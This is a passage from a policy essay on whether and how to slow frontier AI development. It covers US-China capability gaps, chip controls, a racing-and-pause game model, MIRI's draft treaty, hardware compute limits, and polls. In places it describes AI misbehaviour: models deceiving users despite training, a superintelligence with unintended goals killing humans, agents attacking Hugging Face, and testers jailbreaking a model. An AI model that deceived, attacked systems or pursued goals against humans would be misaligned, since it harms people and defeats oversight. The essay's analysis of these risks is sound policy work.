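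Public tests probably understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public test of software repairs, against 87 percent for Opus 4.8, and 42 percent against 61 percent on a private test of translating programs into other languages.

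Unreleased models make all these figures less certain. If the leader holds a finished model for L months before release and the follower holds one for F months, the real gap is the published gap plus L minus F. AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, but the company did not release Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public until June. Counting from public release therefore misses at least two months of that lead. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro 11 days before it published the weights.

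Measurements of a public model's hacking skill can also understate what the company can build. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. Outsiders do not know L or F for the newest models, and unreleased models matter most to this argument because companies use them to develop the next ones.

A developer three months behind is also not necessarily able to take the lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that China is not certain to catch up, and predicts that revenue will do more than technical ability to decide the long-term contest.

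### What the followers take from the leaders

A follower that learns from the leader will tend to slow down when the leader does. The most disputed way of learning is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, many people believed the charge because Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro, which arrived in October despite those defences, the clearest counterexample. Moonshot, its developer, attributes the gains of the earlier K3 to original designs, including a new training algorithm.

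One release cannot settle this. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot could have used material it collected before the defences went up. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese development told Reuters it was one of several factors.

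Chinese developers also depend on American chips. Export controls restrict sales to China, but companies there could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

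If Moonshot is right, the American government can slow its main rivals without their consent, which weakens the premise that they would continue at full speed. But the controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance, and he thought a determined government could afford the difference.

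### How long a three-month lead would last

The three-month lead in this illustration comes from Raschka's figure, and everything else is an assumption. Capability is measured in months of ordinary progress. The leader starts at 3 and slows to half speed, so after t months it reaches 3 + 0.5t. The follower starts at 0.

If the follower is independent, it keeps its normal speed and reaches t. It catches up with the leader when 3 + 0.5t = t, which is after 6 months.

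If half of the follower's progress derives from the leader, its independent work adds 0.5t over t months. The other half slows with the leader and adds only 0.25t. The follower catches up when 3 + 0.5t = 0.75t, which is after 12 months.

In general, a lead of G months lasts for

G / [(1 − d) × (1 − v)] months

where d is the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader, and v is the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old one. A lead of 6.5 months, as in Barry's estimate for hacking, would last 13 months against an independent follower and 26 months against a half-dependent one.

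The 12-month result assumes that copying slows down as soon as the leader does. A follower might instead keep copying at full speed from models the leader has already released, and draw level after 6 months. It would then have nothing left to copy and would advance through its own work at half speed, the same as the leader, so the two would stay level. A follower that relies on copying can therefore catch up more easily than it can overtake.

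### Who is less careful

The Future of Life Institute's index directly compares companies' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection of whistleblowers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
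| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

Counting Google DeepMind as American, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74. The premise is true on average, but the range among American companies is nearly twice the difference between the two averages. xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

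An American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released leading models in September and October 2026. If one of them slowed down alone, another would pass it long before the Chinese company Moonshot did. Whether the new leader was less careful would depend on which company it was. A slowdown that covered every American company would remove this problem, leaving only the question of how American developers compare with those in other countries.

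The grades are limited evidence of how careful a company is. The institute campaigns for restraint, and its reviewers relied on public documents and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The reviewers thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, since neither company had published a safety framework. They criticised Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, but state rules can make a company careful even without a policy of its own. The index does not cover Moonshot, the closest follower.

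Tests of the models show a clearer difference. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten exercises that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found no refusals in its own hacking and biology tasks.

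Chinese companies make this worse by publishing their models' weights. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone can easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. But Amazon, an American company, published Ergo's weights too, and Moonshot, a Chinese one, gave up some of K3.1 Pro's abilities for the sake of safety.

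American companies have a much smaller advantage on the danger that most worries supporters of a slowdown, developers losing control of their own systems. In the index's category for this danger, existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and every other company failed. The July attack on Hugging Face came from the agents of an American company, OpenAI. The premise that American companies are more careful is therefore well supported for misuse of published models, but much less so for loss of control.

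### Whether a rival would stop out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, question the premise that rivals would never slow down. They extend the 2013 racing model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. The model has four main variables:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead.
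- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. Both states pay it, whoever causes the disaster, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is high, a lead says little about who will win.

If both sides do the same thing, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against one that pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in lead, but if it wins, it loses control with a probability of 15 percent. Let r stand for this 0.15, and q for a state's chance of losing if both pause. When its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too if

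C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold for C of 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that cheats by racing raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, but at C = 1.6 each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.61, so it still expects 0.82 × 0.61, or about 0.5. If C is any higher, the state expects less from cheating than from pausing.

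A similar formula gives the cost C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Together, the formulas produce four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The table shows the values of C for each, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
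| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the trust world, each state prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to race, so inspections and diplomacy could change the outcome. Critics of a slowdown fear the subversion world. A smaller prize (W) or more uncertainty (σ) makes a joint pause easier. For equal states, either reducing W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 halves the threshold to about 0.8.

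The model's weakest assumption is that a pausing state can still win. A state that pauses while an equally strong rival races has an 18 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first. That may fit slow and careful development, but not a moratorium. If a paused state could not win, pausing against a racing rival would never be the better choice, however large C was, because the rival would create the same danger either way and the paused state would only give up its own chance of winning. The safe harmony column would then disappear.

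The case for a joint pause still holds after this change. Suppose that a moratorium preserves the status quo, which each state values at 0.5, and that a state that secretly breaks it is certain to win. Cheating is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3. A state that fears extinction much more than it wants to win should therefore keep the agreement if it believes the other side will. It needs some way to check that the other side is complying, which the model does not include.

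The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. At a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner will join a mutual pause once the cost reaches 0.4, while the laggard will join only once it reaches 2.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but most of their evidence comes from open letters, American opinion polls and Western institutions, so it is a weak guide to how China's leaders would weigh the risk. Rapid progress may also be reducing σ by making superintelligence seem more achievable, and in this model a lower σ encourages racing.

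The 15 percent risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. At a 5 percent risk, the threshold for equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.9. They acknowledge that a real contest would unfold over years, could involve more than two states, and might continue after the first superintelligence. It would also involve politicians who care about the next election. The model still shows that a rival's refusal to slow down depends on what it fears and expects, so nobody can take that refusal for granted.

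### Spending a lead on caution

Who leads in AI matters only to the extent that the winner can control what it builds. If two people put the same value on beating a rival when the winner keeps control, the one who is 90 percent confident of control should value winning nine times as much as the one who is 10 percent confident. The first has good reason to worry about China taking the lead, while the second should care much more about having time to make control more likely.

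Although Aschenbrenner is optimistic about controlling AI, he wants the United States to build a lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would let the country do this safely and then offer China a deal that included safety rules, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

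Today's public lead is three months, much closer to the two months he feared. In the illustration, a three-month lead allows a total delay of three months if the follower is independent and six months if it is half-dependent. His six-month delay would therefore use up the whole lead even with a half-dependent follower.

Racing now would not give the leader more total time for safety research before an independent follower catches up. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 12 months of ordinary progress away for the follower and 9 months away for the leader. The follower will arrive in month 12 whatever the leader does. The leader can run at full speed and then wait three months, or run at three-quarters speed throughout, and safety researchers get 12 months either way. Doubling the leader's speed would lengthen the wait at the end but not the total.

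If half of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the follower arrives in month 15, again regardless of whether the leader slows down early or late. The timing affects only which models researchers can study in the meantime and how easily the leader might pass the dangerous level by mistake. Davidson's preference for a late pause and Elmore's fear of waiting too long reflect this trade-off.

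Better security against theft and effective chip controls would add time by slowing the follower. Aschenbrenner called for securing the laboratories before anything else, and a supporter of a slowdown could agree with him on that.

His plan also depends on the leader being willing to stop while it is ahead, and recent experience is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. A single company that paused would soon lose its lead to its American rivals, but a government that slowed all of them together could use the United States' whole lead over China.

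## 2025 and 2026: proposals for an international halt, and who supports slowing down

If China also slowed down, the United States could be cautious without giving up its lead. The 2023 open letter asked companies to stop for six months. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and researchers proposed an international halt that might last for decades.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. By mid-2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter. The signatories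 included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

The statement calls for a moratorium, although Stuart Russell, who signed it, disputes the label. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as saying that it is not "a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The two descriptions differ mostly in emphasis, since under either one nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence until the statement's conditions were met.

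The statement calls for a limit on how capable AI can become, but not on how fast companies develop it below that limit. A company could double its pace and still comply if it stopped short of superintelligence. Hardin writes that the signatories want controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". For now, the ban would not address the concern that AI is already advancing too fast.

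It is also unclear where the ceiling lies. The statement describes AI that outperforms every human at essentially all cognitive tasks, while the announcement refers to "most cognitive tasks", a threshold developers might reach considerably sooner. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will reach either threshold, so a workable law would have to limit something inspectors can measure in advance. The statement also does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how much of the public would have to agree.

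### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, published in September 2025, gives the strongest version of the case for a halt. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can find a model's goals by reading its billions of numbers, or edit those numbers to give it better goals. In their view, training a model to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but not necessarily the ones its developers intended. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with unintended goals would have no reason to keep humans alive. It might kill them to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else, and it would be better at planning than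 anyone who tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, whichever company or country builds it.

Developers already have evidence for the early steps of this argument, because their models sometimes deceive users despite training meant to prevent it. It is much harder to show that the conclusion is certain, but the case for a halt does not require certainty. MIRI argues in its draft treaty that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

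### MIRI's draft treaty, step by step

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the work of MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, while people go on using the models they already have. The draft begins by limiting the size of training runs:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without asking.
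- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.

The ceiling is far below the size of frontier models. It is a hundredth of the size at which California's disclosure law starts to apply, and a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous.

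To enforce a limit on calculations, governments have to find the chips that do them. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The drafters' figures show why the line is so low:

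| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy they are to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard from about here down |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |

The middle of the table is the weak point because a hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in less than two weeks, and the drafters are unsure whether anyone would find it. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

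Inspectors at a registered data centre would have to tell training apart from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore serve its customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs the operator had declared. If they still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

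The draft would also ban some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, could continue. Governments would interview people who used to do the banned research, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might resume it. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

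A government that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. But approval must be unanimous, and the council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers.

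Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other members agree not to treat this as aggression. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Yudkowsky proposed much the same in 2023, without the procedural rules. Such threats might deter a small country, but bombing data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Compliance by those two would depend mainly on each believing that the other also fears superintelligence, as in the joint pause that Roussel and colleagues modelled. The drafters accept that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

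### Building the limit into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would rely more on hardware. In one version, every AI chip has a budget of calculations. When the chip uses up its budget, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence from a regulator. The regulator would normally renew licences, but could pause large-scale training by refusing to.

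A more ambitious version seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. This processor counts the calculations behind every intermediate result and passes the count on as a receipt. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model, which is the figure a training limit would cap.

Manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a determined government could probably defeat it. A tamper-proof version would take several years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might divide a large run into small jobs that each stay under the limit. Their proposal therefore includes a global register of chips, identity checks on people who rent computing power, and controls on chip production and exports.

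Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a treaty much like MIRI's and concentrates on how to end it. The three designs differ most in what happens after the limit takes effect:

| | MIRI's draft | Compute Pause Button | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Inspectors at registered data centres | Limits inside the chips, backed by a register | Left to other proposals |
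| Response to better training methods | Ban the research that produces them | Experts lower the limit | Accept some progress |
| Duration | Unlimited | Until regulators renew the licences | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice for a country that wants to leave | 12 months | Unspecified | 4 months |

MIRI's approach mostly uses existing methods, but it requires foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. The Pause Button would be less intrusive if the hardware worked, but a government that wanted a halt soon would have to start with inspectors.

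### Why a halt needs information

All three designs depend on information that companies and governments now keep to themselves. MIRI's inspectors need to know where the chips are, what code and data go into a training run, and who is working on what. The Pause Button needs records of who owns and rents computing power. Finke's exit conditions need evidence of how well safety methods work. Without this information, neither government could check that the other was keeping to the limit.

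Most of the information could stay confidential, as Tomas the virologist wanted. Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments would receive the inspectors' findings, and the inspectors would have to protect commercial and military secrets. Two governments can check a limit in private, but ending a halt may require more openness because scientists cannot reach a broad consensus on evidence that most of them are not allowed to see.

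Transparency rules can exist without limits on development, as California's SB 53 illustrates. If MIRI's draft treaty kept every register, report and inspection but set no limit on training, a developer could still start a training run a thousand times larger than the last. In the first two stages of MIRI's timetable, the United States and China only exchange information about their data centres and give notice of major training runs. They begin to negotiate limits in the third stage.

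Al Ramiah and colleagues consider it inadequate to track chips without any power to restrict their use, or to pass a restriction without any way to check compliance.

### If training methods keep improving

A fixed limit permits stronger models every year as training methods improve. If the calculations needed to train an equally strong model fall by a factor of 3 a year, the estimate MIRI's drafters use, then in two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. At Ho's best guess, a factor of 10 a year, that point would come in about 14 months. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. The drafters doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong.

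This is why they want to ban research. If a ban cut the improvement in methods to 20 percent a year, it would take about 15 years for one chip to do what 16 can do with today's methods. Nobody knows whether a ban could slow improvement that much. Governments can stop funding and publication fairly easily, but a few people with ordinary computers might still find a new approach, and one discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress, as the design behind today's language models was.

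Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit as methods improve, based on tests of what models can do at each size. These updates could account for published methods, but the experts would not know about secret ones.

The drafters also warn that a treaty gets harder to design over time. In August 2025 they thought that current models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once AI systems can do much of the research themselves, inspectors also have to monitor what finished models are working on. AI systems are increasingly able to do this research, so a treaty signed now would probably need more monitoring than the draft provides.

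### How much surveillance it would take

Monitoring research would affect thousands of scientists, whereas monitoring large groups of chips would affect few private individuals, because hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware. Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers about their work, and the treaty's Director-General could immediately widen the definition of banned research for up to 30 days if waiting seemed dangerous. US law already restricts information about nuclear weapons design, even when private researchers discover it themselves, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

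The drafters reply that carrying on would be worse for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible would see immediate surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arrive. In 2023, Nora Belrose feared that a body strong enough to enforce a pause might become a tyranny. Her fear applies less to an agency that either Washington or Beijing can overrule, though that veto also makes the agency less able to catch them cheating.

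The amount of surveillance also depends on how much training methods improve. If they nearly stop improving, governments can monitor only large data centres and a limited number of researchers. If they keep improving, governments have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and so more and more people.

### How a halt would end

Some critics fear that a temporary ban would become permanent. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, though MIRI suggests conditions for lifting it, such as an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years. Every council member must agree to change the treaty, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by itself. The conditions might also be hard to meet during a halt. If Belrose was right that alignment researchers learn mainly from new models, a ban on training such models could deprive scientists of the evidence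 they need to reach a consensus.

Finke compares exit conditions by how accurately they track danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they worked in earlier treaties. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. He rates only one condition highly for accuracy, progress in safety research and in society's readiness, and it is harder to verify. The statement's demand for scientific consensus is a condition of this kind.

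One of Finke's examples shows how an apparently precise condition can mislead. In an experiment on protecting a model against misuse, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make it give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. A treaty that ended when a model passed this test would have ended too early, because in a later challenge open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

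Finke therefore recommends that governments postpone the choice, accept the restrictions for five years and set up an organisation to propose exit conditions during that time. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. This protects against a permanent ban, but a country that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposal and wait for the halt to end. A known end date could also produce the sudden jump that critics of the 2023 pause feared.

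Past arms treaties give more reason to worry that a halt would collapse early than that it would become permanent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 in 2019, though neither had an end date. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing country to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and the other members could still attack its AI projects after it left. Finke warns that countries are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. He proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

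### What AI researchers say

Researchers who take the danger seriously do not necessarily want a slowdown. In 2023 AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. MIRI's draft cites the finding that 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

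The survey also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of helping careless rivals should not explain why more of them didn't choose a slower rate. But they answered before most of the progress that has since alarmed people, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers want now.

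In a later Pew Research Center survey, published in 2025, a majority of American AI experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. This is evidence that they support rules, but it doesn't show how fast they want AI development to go. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

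None of this justifies the claim by Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, that "experts want to ban" a race to superintelligence, at least if he means experts in general. The statement's signatories chose themselves, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers declined. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising remedies. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey might reveal unexpected agreement.

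### What the public says

Polls of Americans find large majorities in favour of caution, though their questions differ. The most direct recent question about speed is in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities in both parties said it was too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

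Two campaigning groups have published polls that focus on regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that most voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported a poll taken shortly before the superintelligence statement. The AI Policy Institute had earlier published *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), and a poll that year by the research group Rethink Priorities asked whether an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate AI.

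| Poll | People asked | View | Share | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | Speed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 86% | Rules |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Advanced AI should develop slowly, under heavy regulation | 73% | Speed and rules together |
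| The same | The same | Superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe | 64% | A conditional ban |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | US voters | AI development and use should slow down | 72% | Speed |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | AI needs regulation like the FDA's | 70% | Rules |

The third row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because people who wanted strict rules at today's speed and people who mainly wanted a slower pace could both have chosen "slow, heavily regulated" development. The institute's analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) uses that wording, while its press release calls the answer support for "robust regulation". The same result can therefore be cited as evidence for either complaint. Ines, who wanted openness without a slowdown, would have had to decide whether the regulation or the pace mattered more to her.

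Hardin also quotes Tegmark as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to count everyone except the 5 percent who supported the current unregulated development. But a person can reject unregulated development and still want the country to move quickly under strict rules.

In the AP-NORC poll, people answered separate questions about the speed of AI development and the government's priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 80 percent rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Only 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, so at least 16 percent of adults prioritized human control without saying that the pace was too fast. None of the figures in the table measures support for disclosure alone.

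The effect of wording is harder to measure, because these polls also differ in date and in whom they asked. The difference between 72 percent in 2023 and 64 percent in 2026 does not show that support for a slowdown fell, because one question was about what should happen and the other was about whether the present pace is too fast. Rethink Priorities made a cleaner comparison by repeating an earlier YouGov question about pausing some kinds of AI research. It found slightly less support, and suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason. The Sentience Institute, a research group, also asked a question about slowing AI in two versions, one with more detail, and concluded that the public clearly supported slowing down. Wording therefore seems to affect how large the majority is more than whether there is one.

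CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so many of the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast might oppose MIRI's treaty. Support in a poll also doesn't show how much people care. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 70 percent wanted FDA-style regulation, but 72 percent said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. By 2026, however, AI had become an issue in election campaigns, partly because of data centres.

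The American public seems less persuaded than its leaders by the argument that a slowdown might give China an advantage. President Trump has opposed a slowdown for this reason, but slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China should be a high priority for the government's AI policy. Opinion in China would matter just as much to a treaty that needs both countries. Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, where pollsters have asked about it, but found little data for most other countries.

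## From 2003 to early 2026: what delay costs, and how long it would be worth waiting

Even if China and every other country joined a halt and kept to it, the delay would still do harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Delay would also postpone economic growth and scientific knowledge. Walter, the oncologist who counts the patients harmed by delay, can make this argument without mentioning rivals. Its strength depends on how much safer the delay makes AI and on whose lives count.

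### When future people count fully

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives.

Bostrom still concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what humanity could do with them, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that period, or 10 million years of delay.

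This result depends on counting it as a loss when possible people never come to exist. The same paper considers a *person-affecting* view, on which extinction is bad only for people who exist or will exist. On that view, speed matters a great deal if people alive today might live to enjoy very advanced technology. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a calculation Bostrom returned to in 2026.

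### Whether faster growth could be safer

Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction might still not want to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but end the period sooner.

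In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why this might work. The simpler one is about time, and depends on the same two kinds of danger as Gan's formula. Goff (2025) calls them *state risk*, the danger of living with a technology, and *transition risk*, the danger of inventing it.

If all the risk is state risk, the total danger is the yearly danger at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. The chance of survival is e^(−total). Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 100 years, with a yearly danger of 0.5 percent, and humanity is safe afterward. The total is 0.5, which gives a 61 percent chance of survival. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 78 percent. But if the same total danger came entirely from the inventions, the chance of survival would be 61 percent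 at either speed.

The other reason is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government would spend more on safety. Risk could then rise at first and later fall as an economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised version, published in December 2025, concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

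A commenter on an archived copy of the 2019 discussion objected that fear of rivals can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country is. This is a serious problem for applying the wealth argument to AI, since the companies building it are already rich and several have weakened their safety promises because of competition. Aschenbrenner also warned in the original paper that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth makes the world dangerous quickly and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

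The 2024 result is also about accelerating all technology equally, whereas a pause in AI would hold back one technology while vaccines, computer security and other defences continued to improve. The model is a good reason not to assume that stagnation is safe, but a much weaker reason to hurry the technology that people expect to be the main source of danger.

### Growth against extinction

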